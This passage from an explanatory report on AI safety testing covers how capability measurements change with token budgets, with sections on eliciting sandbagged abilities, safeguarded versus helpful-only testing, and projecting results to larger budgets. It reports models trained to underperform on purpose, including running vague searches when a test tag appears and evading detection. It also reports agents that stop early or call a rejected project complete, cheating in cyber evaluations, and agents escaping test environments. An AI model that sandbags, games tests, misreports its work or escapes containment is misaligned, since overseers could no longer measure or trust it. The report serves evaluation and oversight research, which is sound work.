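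Testers have difficulty providing correct examples when the model is better at the task than they are. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 study, tested whether weaker supervisors could be enough. The Decoder reports that the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time, and used the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B as supervisors. According to MATS, one of the research programmes behind the study, neither fine-tuning on the supervisors' examples nor reinforcement learning was reliable alone, but the combination worked. MATS explains that the imperfect examples broke the model's habit of underperforming, and reinforcement learning could then bring out the rest of its ability.

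### Why more tokens may not reveal a hidden ability

Longer runs and repeated attempts help when a model is trying to succeed and sometimes does, but a model that is holding back may hardly ever succeed. Suppose a model could solve a task half the time when it tries, but solves it only once in 10,000 runs when it holds back. A thousand runs would then have less than a 10% chance of including one success. The capability curve would look flat, yet the same model might solve the task on its first or second attempt for a user whose request didn't look like a test.

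*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good attempts that the model makes, so a model can resist training by avoiding them. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform on four-option questions about hazardous biology. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a version that tried to answer wrongly from 25% to over 50%. Another version always aimed to pick the shortest option, and its accuracy stayed flat even when the researchers sampled more attempts per question during training.

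In a second experiment, the model could search for information. Whenever it saw a tag marking the question as part of a test, it ran vague searches that found little useful information. Reinforcement learning made it search more often, but its accuracy on these questions fell. An agent like this could use up a large token budget and appear to be working hard.

Fine-tuning on correct examples worked much better. On the questions with a search tool, accuracy rose from 80% to 98% after ten training steps. On programming tasks, training on examples from a smaller model restored the hidden ability within about 100 steps. A separate AI model could also identify the sandbagging models from their outputs. Jang and colleagues expected this because their models reasoned openly about underperforming. They warn that better-disguised models might escape both methods.

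Testers with access to a model's internal workings can also alter them directly. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set one feature of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. In 11 password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning. An adjustment based on grade-school science questions also brought out hidden hazardous knowledge, so the method may not need examples of the dangerous task. But the adjustment required depended on whether the model held back because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which a tester may not know. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that switching off a few of a model's components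 can also recover hidden ability while barely affecting its honest performance.

Researchers deliberately created the sandbagging in all these experiments, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary models. Jang and colleagues also examined frontier models they had not trained to underperform. Given enough information about their training, some of these models reasoned explicitly about holding back, and they did so more often when they found the information themselves. The models could work out a strategy but were less likely to carry it out.

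### When more reasoning makes a model harder to misuse

Repeated attempts raise the chance that a model's refusals will fail at least once. But a larger budget can also make a model harder to manipulate, and often does when the model uses it to reason for longer before answering. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one experiment, the models solved arithmetic problems while the prompt included hostile text meant to make them give a particular wrong answer. As the models reasoned for longer, the share of successful attacks fell, in many cases towards zero, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models to resist these attacks.

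There were several exceptions. In some experiments, the first small increases in reasoning made attacks more successful, perhaps because a model needs a minimum of computation to follow the attacker's instructions. Zaremba and colleagues also found attacks aimed at making the model reason less. The most important exception for misuse was that more reasoning did not always lower the success rate when an attacker could word a harmful request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules. Many questions about biology and computer security are ambiguous in this way because legitimate researchers ask them too.

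Users can often choose how long a model reasons, so a developer needs to test the model's refusals at low reasoning settings as well as high ones. The safeguards may be weakest at a different setting from the one that gives the best score on a capability test.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Developers can test a model with its safeguards, to measure how well they work, or without them, to measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. For the test without safeguards, they often use a helpful-only version of the model, which they have trained not to refuse. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should run and report both tests, because how they should act on one result can depend on the other.

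| Result without safeguards | Result with safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Reliably refuses | Probably safe to release, even as weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Reliably refuses | May be safe through a restricted interface, but not as weights |
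| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, the released model scored zero on a set of free-response questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it did better than human experts. Someone who had tested only the released version might have concluded that it lacked the knowledge.

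When Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers in early 2025, few had reported both kinds of test. OpenAI had done so for o1, while Google had published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. More recently, Anthropic reported both in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the published account of the model's tests. The helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself, and the fully trained version refused to take part.

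Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model not to refuse may stop open refusals but leave it underperforming in less obvious ways. Developers can check for this by reading what the model wrote during the test. Anthropic had another Claude model look for signs of refusal or deliberate error in 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only version, according to its account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. A check like this could catch a model that reveals its intentions in writing, but it would be much less likely to catch one that convincingly imitates a weaker model, which is how a sandbagging model got past Taylor and colleagues' testers.

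## Running a test across budgets

Once testers have picked an actor and obtained a suitable version of the model, they can measure how the model's success changes with spending. They have to make most of their choices before the first run. A tester can work out from a 50-million-token run what the model had achieved by 5 million tokens, but can't tell from a run that ended at 5 million what would have happened later.

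### Choosing the tasks and fixing the scaffold

The tasks should resemble what the chosen actor would need to do, and some should be too hard for the model at small budgets, because otherwise a larger budget can't show any improvement. In late 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The British institute graded its 47 hacking tasks by the skill they required, from that of a technical non-expert to that of a well-resourced state (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Only two tasks required an expert's skills and none required a state's, so the test could not have shown at any budget whether o1 would help a state. Experts had developed 32 of the tasks privately, which made it less likely that the answers were in o1's training data.

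Testers should finalize the scaffold using a separate set of practice tasks, so they don't tune it to the test. The two institutes found that the early version of o1 they tested often made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its output. They adjusted the prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors, and then ran the full test again.

The scaffold should stay the same at every budget. Otherwise a tester can't tell whether a gain came from the extra money or from a change in the scaffold. Comparing several models is harder, because the same scaffold may suit some better than others. For a release decision, the scaffold that works best for the model being released matters most. A tester who also wants to track progress may have to run the test twice, once with that scaffold and once with a standard one.

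### Deciding what the model learns during a run

A model does better on many tasks if it is told whether each answer is right, so the tester must decide whether a real user could tell it this. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less so for open-ended expert questions. Telling a model that an intrusion has worked is therefore fair. AISI did this in its cyber tests but gave no hints about partial progress.

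A user usually has no quick way to check advice on a laboratory procedure, so the tester should say only that the answer has been saved, and should score the first or last answer instead of the best one. This may be slightly too strict, since a user could ask another model to choose among the answers. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

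The tester also has to decide what to tell the agent about its budget. METR (2026) recommends stating both the budget and the scoring rule, because people work differently when they have a week than a day. If agents do the same, the first 5 million tokens of a 50-million-token run may achieve less than a run the agent planned for 5 million. METR doesn't know how large this effect is. A tester can check by adding a few separate runs with smaller stated budgets.

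In one case, the token limit actually enforced mattered more than the one stated in the instructions. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) had a model build simulations with a limit of 115,000 output tokens, and the model succeeded in 1 of 48 runs. It typically used up its budget before writing anything. With a limit of 230,000, it succeeded in 32 of 62. In four more runs, the instructions still gave the lower limit but the scaffold allowed the higher one, and all four succeeded. The larger budget also cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of at least eight, because fewer runs ended without producing anything.

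### Setting the caps

A tester can get a first estimate of the cap from how long the task takes a skilled person, using the power law that AISI found:

tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b

Here a is a constant that the tester has to estimate from tasks whose token use is known, and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. The Last Ones is a 20-hour task that needs 30 million tokens. Scaling up from it gives an estimate of 49 to 60 million tokens for a 40-hour task and 93 to 150 million for a 100-hour task.

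These figures are minimums, because AISI fitted the relationship to the cheapest successful run on each task. A cap at the minimum would cut off most runs that would otherwise succeed, so it makes sense to set the cap several times higher. The fit also leaves out tasks that no model solved, and some of those may need a far larger budget.

Human time is a much poorer guide to small differences between tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.32 (1 would be perfect agreement) between token use on 500 software tasks and experts' ratings of how long each would take an engineer. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that models in METR's data had very similar chances of success on 4-minute and 15-minute tasks.

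These results are compatible with AISI's. Most of the software tasks were short, while AISI's tasks range from minutes to many hours, and a broad trend is easier to see over a wider range. The time a task takes a human can therefore help a tester choose between 5 million and 50 million tokens, but not between 5 million and 7 million. If the tasks vary a lot in length, the longest should determine the token cap.

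The tester also needs a rule for counting tokens, because most of what the scaffold sends at each step is text the model has already processed. Providers can cache that text and charge less for it. In one successful run in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, the record grew to 164,000 tokens over 153 requests, but each request typically contained only about 2,900 new tokens.

*When Agents Slow Down* counted cached tokens in full. *Agent in a Bottle* counted each one as a tenth of a new input token, and each output token as two. A run that uses 40 million cached tokens, 1 million new input tokens and 200,000 output tokens comes to 41.2 million under the first rule and 5.4 million under the second. *When Agents Slow Down* argues that on a logarithmic axis the choice moves the curve sideways without changing its shape, so it shouldn't affect whether a tester sees a plateau. But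 the same numerical cap can allow nearly eight times as much usage under one rule as under the other.

Other limits should be loose enough that a long run ends at the token cap. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each reply from the model and repeated any run in which a reply took longer. When a command took longer than three minutes, the scaffold stopped it and returned an error, so the agent could try something else. If a task involves costly experiments or rented computers, METR would add those costs to the budget.

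### Repeating the runs

AISI ran each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times per model. Five runs are plenty for a task that a model always solves but far too few for one it solves 1% of the time, so the usual practice of running every task the same number of times wastes money on the easy tasks.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool AISI developed to address this. It stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the estimated success rate is precise enough or further runs no longer change the range of uncertainty. In trials with 200 questions and ten planned repeats of each, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% without changing the overall conclusions. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the trials used public benchmarks, including MATH and a set of multiple-choice science questions. A test that planned only five runs per task would have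 fewer runs to cut.

Stopping early is riskiest when the model almost never succeeds, because one rare success may be what the tester is looking for. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Testers can also run the tool without letting it stop anything, and compare its estimates with the full results before relying on it.

Running each task more times doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. Suppose a model always solves the same 43% of a 71-task suite and never solves the rest. A different sample of 71 similar tasks could easily give a score six points higher or lower, even if the tester ran each task a thousand times. *New Report*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

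### Drawing the curve

McFadyen and colleagues built their curves from the moment at which each run first reached its final score. For run i, let s be that score, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let κ be the number of tokens the run had used when it got there. The run's own curve is a single step:

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The capability curve is the average over all N runs:

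S(t) = (S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

Suppose a tester runs one task five times with a cap of 50 million tokens. Three runs succeed, after 3 million, 12 million and 40 million tokens, and two fail. The curve is at zero below 3 million tokens, then rises to 20% at 3 million, 40% at 12 million and 60% at 40 million. The same five runs therefore give an estimate for every budget below the cap, without further runs. If a task has partial credit, as The Last Ones does for its 32 steps, s can be the share completed.

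These formulas count a run as successful from its first correct answer onward, so the curve can never fall. This is appropriate if the user can recognise a correct answer, but otherwise it overstates performance.

### Checking for a plateau

To see whether a curve is still rising where the test ends, McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate y at the cap with the rate at half the cap:

slope at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10 2

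Dividing the gain from one doubling of the budget by log10 2 (about 0.301) gives the gain per tenfold increase. Their threshold for weak growth is one percentage point.

Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of runs by 25 million tokens and 43% by 50 million. The slope is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. This is ten times AISI's mark, so the 43% is a lower bound on what the model could do with more money. The slope describes only the last doubling, so it can't be used to predict that the model will reach 53% at 500 million tokens.

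The number of runs affects how strict AISI's mark is. With five runs of each of 71 tasks, or 355 runs in total, one success in the second half of the budget adds about 0.28 points. That gives a slope of 0.94, just below the mark, while two successes give 1.9. The single success could still be the first time any model has completed a particularly dangerous task, so a tester should look at which tasks the model first solved near the cap, even if the average curve has levelled off.

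A small test can also miss a rising curve. If each run has a 2% chance of succeeding for the first time during the last doubling, the true slope is nearly 7 points. A tester with only 20 independent runs would see no new successes in that doubling about two thirds of the time, and would record a plateau. Too few runs can also make the curve look too steep. In the five-run example above, a single success at 40 million tokens produces a slope of 66 points.

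AISI is also trying to define what it calls minimum informative budgets. It checks whether a model's reach, the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs, has stopped rising as the budget grows. Suppose a model reaches 35 of the 71 tasks with 20 million tokens and the same 35 with 50 million, while its average success rate rises from 38% to 43%. The extra tokens made it more reliable on tasks it could already do. Under AISI's approach, 20 million tokens would be enough to find out which tasks the model can solve, but not how often it succeeds.

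This could save testers a lot of money, but they have to spend more than the minimum to find out what it is. They would also have to find it again for each new model, since newer models tend to make better use of large budgets. Reach can also miss rare successes. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least two of five runs succeed is only about 2%.

### Finding out why runs failed

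A flat curve is good evidence of a limit only if the runs failed because the model could not do the task. Testers can usually tell why a run failed from how it ended and from its transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did.

| Problem | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A turn or time limit ended the run | Many failures stop at the same turn or hour with tokens left over | Raise the limit |
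| The model repeated itself | The last few answers are nearly identical | Start fresh runs |
| The agent gave up early | It declares the work finished with most of the budget unspent | Prompt it to continue |
| The score counts the best of many answers | The score drops when only the first or last answer counts | Score the answer a real user would choose |
| There were too few runs | One run changes the slope a great deal | Add runs, especially on unsolved tasks |
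| Models had unequal budgets | The scores come from different caps or counting rules | Compare the curves at the same budget |

Stopping runs when the model repeats itself can create a plateau. On FrontierMath without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run after three equivalent answers in a row. This rule stopped 94% of runs, and only 6% used the whole token budget. The rule saves money when a model is stuck, but the language model that applies it may do so more strictly on some benchmarks than on others, and a stopped run might occasionally have found a new approach on the next try.

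Agents also stop before they need to. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents two research projects and let them check their remaining tokens, outside computing and time at any point. Both runs used less than half of their budget for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, even though its own automated reviewer had just rejected the paper again. For another benchmark, PostTrainBench, the testers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. An attacker would surely do the same, so safety testers should also prompt agents to continue when they stop early.

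Successful runs need checking too, because a model that gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test has not shown the intended skill, although it may have shown another one that matters. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In the o1 test, cyber experts from three American government bodies, including the National Security Agency, reviewed transcripts. They would struggle to read every run at today's lengths. AISI has since released Transect, a tool to help people follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely.

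### What a test costs

Testing one model five times on each of AISI's 71 tasks takes 355 runs, which would cost about $3,550 at $10 a run. At $60 a run, slightly more than the most expensive run AISI and Irregular reported at this cap, the total would be $21,300. A government or a large developer can easily afford either. Comparing models and methods costs more because it takes more runs. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models ten times each on 398 tasks, for a total of 23,880 runs.

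If each run cost $10 million, the amount Noam Brown suggests a wealthy state could spend, the same 355 runs would cost $3.55 billion. One run would cost as much as testing about 2,800 models on the whole suite at AISI's usual budget.

Between these extremes, a tester can get more from the same money by spending it unevenly. Tasks that the model solves every time need few repeats, so the tester can spend the savings on more and longer runs of the unsolved ones. If $3,000 of runs on a task all fail, the tester can rule out an average cost per success below $1,000 for that task. Doing this for 20 unsolved tasks would cost $60,000, which is far more than the basic test but still affordable for a well-funded tester.

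Creating new tasks can cost more than running the tests. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. That would pay for at least 14 full runs of AISI's suite.

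Time is often scarcer than money. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use the model. Five runs of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, at the median of 42.6 hours each, would take about nine days if the testers could do only one at a time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

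Agents also left their test environments during cyber evaluations in 2026, so the budget for long runs must include isolation and monitoring.

### How practice has changed since 2024

The American half of the o1 test shows how much larger cyber tests have become in less than two years.

| | American test of o1, 2024 | AISI's capture-the-flag suite, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 | 71 |
| Runs per task | 10 | 5 |
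| Limit on each run | 100 messages | 50 million tokens |
| What the model sees of earlier steps | The record of all of them | A summary once the record gets long |

The American institute reported that o1 solved 35% of tasks on an average attempt and 45% in at least one of ten attempts. The best of the older models solved 30% and 35%. The institute also plotted success against the number of messages, and o1 was still solving new tasks after the other models' curves had begun to flatten. So there was already a sign in 2024 that the limit was too low for the newest model.

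US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that they spent much less than it would have cost to have a person do the tasks, so their results may understate what o1 could do. UK AISI added that it had too little time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. UK AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports both reach and reliability at each. Some of its evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens.

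### Reporting the limits

Readers can't judge a low score unless they know what stopped the runs, and most published results leave this out. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources and found other limits missing besides the token limit.

| Limit | Sources that did not give it |
|---|---|
| Turns | 93% |
| Cost | 93% |
| Time | 77% |
| Tokens | 69% |
| Runs per task | 56% |
| Answers allowed per run | 46% |

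Some of these tests may have had no turn or cost limit to report, but a reader can't tell that from an omission. *Evaluation Cards* found systematic gaps in what publishers disclosed across a much wider set of 101,843 results from 5,816 models.

Shared standards are at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark testing. The draft covers limits on agents' tokens, time and cost, and the conditions for ending an open-ended task, according to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*. But the practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of agents and refers readers to NIST's guide and a METR protocol.

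Even without an agreed standard, a tester can report the exact model version, whether its safeguards were on, the scaffold, the feedback and the scoring rule. The report should state every limit, including those that no run reached, and explain how tokens were counted. If it also includes the full curve, its slope at the cap and the share of runs that ended for each reason, readers can judge whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the budget.

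## Estimating results at budgets too expensive to run

AISI pays about $10 for a typical run, while a state could spend a million times as much on a single problem. Brown therefore wants safety testers to measure a model at budgets they can afford, then estimate what it would do with more test-time compute. In his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposes plotting performance against compute and updating developers' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic heavy use.

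Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that attackers will adapt as they spend. They can generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve them, and put more compute into the approaches that seem to be working. He wants every safety claim to be labeled with the conditions under which it holds. A tester who followed both proposals might report 30% success at a measured budget, an estimated range for ten times that budget, and the assumptions behind the range.

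Methods for estimating these results are immature. AISI wrote in March 2026 that testers may need ways to estimate the results of long runs from shorter ones. In July it still listed this as an open question and said it was developing methods. Demand for such methods is growing because, Axios reports, rising compute costs are putting financial pressure on safety testers.

### Three curves through the same two points

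AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose a tester wants to know how often it would succeed with 500 million, which might cost $100 a run.

The simplest projection is a straight line against the logarithm of the budget, a pattern AISI's own success rates have roughly followed. The success rate rose by 25 points as the budget grew from 2 million to 50 million, which is a 25-fold increase, or about 1.4 tenfold steps. That is about 18 points per tenfold step, so the projected success rate at 500 million is 48%.

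A straight line eventually passes 100%, which is impossible. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, avoids this because the quantity that rises in a straight line is the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are −2.94 at a 5% success rate and −0.85 at 30%, a rise of 1.5 for each tenfold increase in budget. If this trend continues, another tenfold increase would bring the log-odds to 0.65, which is a success rate of 66%. The model may also have already reached a plateau and stay at 30%.

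| Budget per run | Cost at today's price | Straight line | S-curve | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million tokens | $100 | 48% | 66% | 30% |
| 5 billion | $1,000 | 66% | 90% | 30% |
| 50 billion | $10,000 | 84% | 97% | 30% |

All three curves pass exactly through both measurements, so the measurements give no reason to prefer one. Other curves are also possible. METR notes that returns to spending sometimes follow a power law and may follow no consistent pattern.

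A measurement in between would have limited use. At 10 million tokens, the straight line gives 17.5% and the S-curve gives 13%. With 100 runs, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, too wide to distinguish the two estimates.

Even if a tester knew which shape was right, measurement error would still leave a wide range of estimates. If the 30% came from 30 successes in 100 independent runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 40%. Even if the 5% were exactly right, the straight line would then give between 32% and 65% at 500 million tokens, and the S-curve between 46% and 80%.

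Brown's $10 million is a million times AISI's $10. The straight line reaches 100% at about $82,000 a run. At $10 million, the S-curve is above 99.9% and the plateau is still at 30%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which curve is chosen.

### Testing a projection on data already collected

A tester can check a projection without paying for more runs, because long runs include the results for smaller budgets. The tester can set aside the results from the top tenfold range of budgets, fit a curve to the rest, and compare its projection with the results set aside.

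Suppose the model in AISI's example had also been measured at 5 million tokens. The table uses two invented results for that budget and fits each curve to the scores at 2 million and 5 million.

| Success at 5 million | Straight line at 50 million | S-curve at 50 million | Plateau at 50 million | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 30% | 60% | 12% | 30% |
| 9% | 19% | 33% | 9% | 30% |

With 12% at 5 million tokens, the straight line is almost exactly right and the S-curve is far too high. With 9%, the S-curve comes much closer. In 100 runs, these two results differ by only three successes. A tester should therefore repeat the check on other models and sets of tasks before trusting either shape, and use the typical error as a guide to the uncertainty of the next projection. If the tester tries several shapes and keeps the one that did best, they need fresh data to test it independently.

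Passing this check supports projecting results across about one more tenfold increase in budget, since that is the range the check tested. The check also assumes that the first part of a long run is like a short run, which may be wrong if the agent plans around its budget.

On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI has since found that the latest models score higher still with budgets above 100 million. Assuming a plateau at 50 million would therefore have been wrong for those models. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues judged from the look of the curves that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 would probably level off soon after the 30-million-token cap, although both were still above the threshold for weak growth. That is also a projection, which longer runs could check.

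### What single tasks show that the average hides

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues studied the curve for each task separately in two agent evaluations. Two of the researchers also worked on McFadyen's study. They found that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. The curve for a single task is therefore roughly S-shaped, because success is rare below some budget and then rises over a fairly narrow range. They approximated this curve with a random walk, a process that moves forward or back in chance steps.

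This can explain why the average looks like a straight line. If the budgets that tasks require are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in budget allows the same number of new tasks to be solved. The line continues only while there are more tasks to solve, and the results below the cap don't show how many of the unsolved tasks require a budget just above it.

It also distinguishes long runs from repeated short ones. If each independent attempt has a small chance of success, raising the overall chance from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts. A longer run can achieve the same increase with a much smaller rise in budget, so a formula for repeated attempts is a poor way to predict the results of a longer run.

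In a hypothetical example, a model typically needs 200 million tokens for a task, and about two thirds of its runs would finish within a factor of 1.6 of that figure. Its chance of success is about 0.13% with 50 million tokens and 98% with 500 million. Five runs at the lower budget would almost certainly all fail, and the tester couldn't tell from those failures whether the model needed more tokens or was unable to do the task at all. The tester can use the time a person needs for the task as evidence that the budget was too small, but not as proof that the model would succeed with a larger one.

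For this reason, Jorgensen and colleagues find it hard to predict, from limited data and older models, which additional tasks a new model can solve. They had more success telling successive generations of models apart, which took only 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. They did this with Bayesian fits, which combine prior assumptions about the curves with the observed results. The full evaluation needed five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens. Short runs may therefore give an early sign that a new model is stronger, but predicting its success rate on the hardest tasks from them is much harder. They still expect testers to keep increasing the budgets of long runs, and see their method as a supplement to those runs.

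### Estimating thousands of attempts from a few

Repeated independent attempts are easier to project, because the main unknown is how much tasks differ in difficulty. A beta-binomial estimator assumes that the success rates of the tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two constants, α and β. The average chance of solving a task in k attempts is then

average pass@k = 1 − [β(β + 1)…(β + k − 1)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + k − 1)]

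For large k, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−α), which is the same power law that appears in experiments with repeated sampling.

Two models might each solve 10% of tasks on an average attempt, the first with α = 0.3 and β = 2.7 and the second with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. More of the tasks are nearly impossible for the second model. With 100 attempts per task, the first model would solve 68% of the tasks and the second only 41%. A tester can start to tell them apart with two attempts per task, because the first model would succeed both times on about 3% of tasks and the second on 5.5%.

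Schaeffer and colleagues, who explained the power law, also showed that fitting the distribution of success rates estimates the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting the average curve. In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that when data were limited, a beta-binomial method predicted results at large numbers of attempts more accurately than standard curve fitting. They also recommend using more of the attempts on harder problems.

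*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) shows that such predictions can fail badly if they ignore the token budget. It compared several methods on 1,387 questions, with ten answers per question from each of ten configurations. These are its results for a limit of 128 tokens.

| | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 0.14% | 0.20% |
| Simple prediction, ignoring tokens | 15.8% | 28.2% |
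| Simple prediction, allowing for tokens | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Beta-binomial, ignoring tokens | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Beta-binomial, allowing for tokens | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Even the best prediction is more than four times too high. It gets the effect of a second attempt about right. Actual success rose by around 40% and the prediction by 35%, while both simple predictions nearly doubled. But the comparison used a budget of only 128 tokens and at most ten attempts, so it is weak evidence about thousands of long agent runs.

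The beta distribution has another weakness that matters more for safety. It assumes no task has a success rate of exactly zero, so the formula always approaches 100% as attempts increase. A tester could add a group of impossible tasks to the model, but couldn't tell from a handful of failed runs how large that group should be.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Sometimes the danger comes from the huge number of requests a model receives, even if nobody spends much on any one of them. A test with 1,000 requests could easily miss a behaviour that appears once in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) addressed this by looking at the riskiest requests in a small sample. It estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour for each request, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably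 as the number of requests grew.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, the hundredth riskiest produces the behaviour once in 10 million answers, the tenth riskiest once in a million, and the riskiest once in 100,000. The probability rises tenfold with each tenfold step up the ranking. If that pattern continued for three more steps, the riskiest of a million requests would produce the behaviour once in 100 answers. A tester who had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

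Testers can sometimes measure the probability of a rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so testers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular answer to get the probability of that answer. This doesn't work for an agent's whole run, because the outcome also depends on what its tools and the network return, and many different sequences of actions can lead to the same result.

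Jones and colleagues' forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. That is a better record than most methods here have, but the forecasts depend on future requests resembling the sample. The attackers Cerruti describes would search for the worst requests and improve them, so they could find dangerous ones much sooner than ordinary users would.

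### Splitting a task into milestones

If a task has many stages, a tester can measure success at each one separately. The chance of completing the whole task is the chance of passing the first stage, times the chance of passing the second given the first, and so on. With ten stages at 50% each, the model would complete the task about once in 1,000 runs. Measuring that rate directly would take thousands of runs, but a tester could estimate it roughly with a few dozen runs per stage, each begun from a prepared starting point.

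Errors in the stage estimates also multiply. If the tester estimates every stage at 45% when the truth is 50%, the final figure is only about a third of the correct value. The method also assumes that starting from a prepared position is the same as reaching it through the model's own work. In a real run, the model might arrive with useful information from earlier stages, or with a record full of mistakes.

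Milestones are useful even without this calculation, because partial progress can appear long before the first complete success. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and the table shows what would happen if each were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure.

| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
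| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A tester who counted only complete attacks would see almost no successes at a 90% success rate per step, but would see them in about half of runs at 98%. The average number of steps completed gives more warning. The earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, for which this calculation gives a 46% chance of finishing. AISI saw 3 successes in 10 attempts, which is compatible with 46% but also with much lower rates. Real steps vary in difficulty, so a model can move quickly through the early ones and then stop at one it cannot do.

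### Measuring how much help a model needs

An expert can also help the model past the places where it gets stuck. In one version, expert best-of-N, the model suggests several next steps and the expert picks the best. If the expert picks from eight suggestions three times, evaluators assume that the model would have had a one-in-eight chance of choosing correctly each time. Its estimated chance of succeeding alone is then 1/8 × 1/8 × 1/8, or about 0.2%.

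This estimate will usually be too low, because more than one of the eight suggestions may have worked. If half of them would have worked each time, the real chance is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed both the milestone and the expert method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Højmark and colleagues tested them in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). Both methods gave steadier estimates than repeating the task, but the milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks, and the expert method underestimated it more severely on all the tasks. In safety testing, underestimates are the worse kind of error because they can make a model look safer than it is. The amount of help a model needs is still worth recording, because a model that needs one hint to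 complete a dangerous task is a greater concern than one that needs twenty, especially if some users know enough to supply the hint.

### Why cheap runs can mislead

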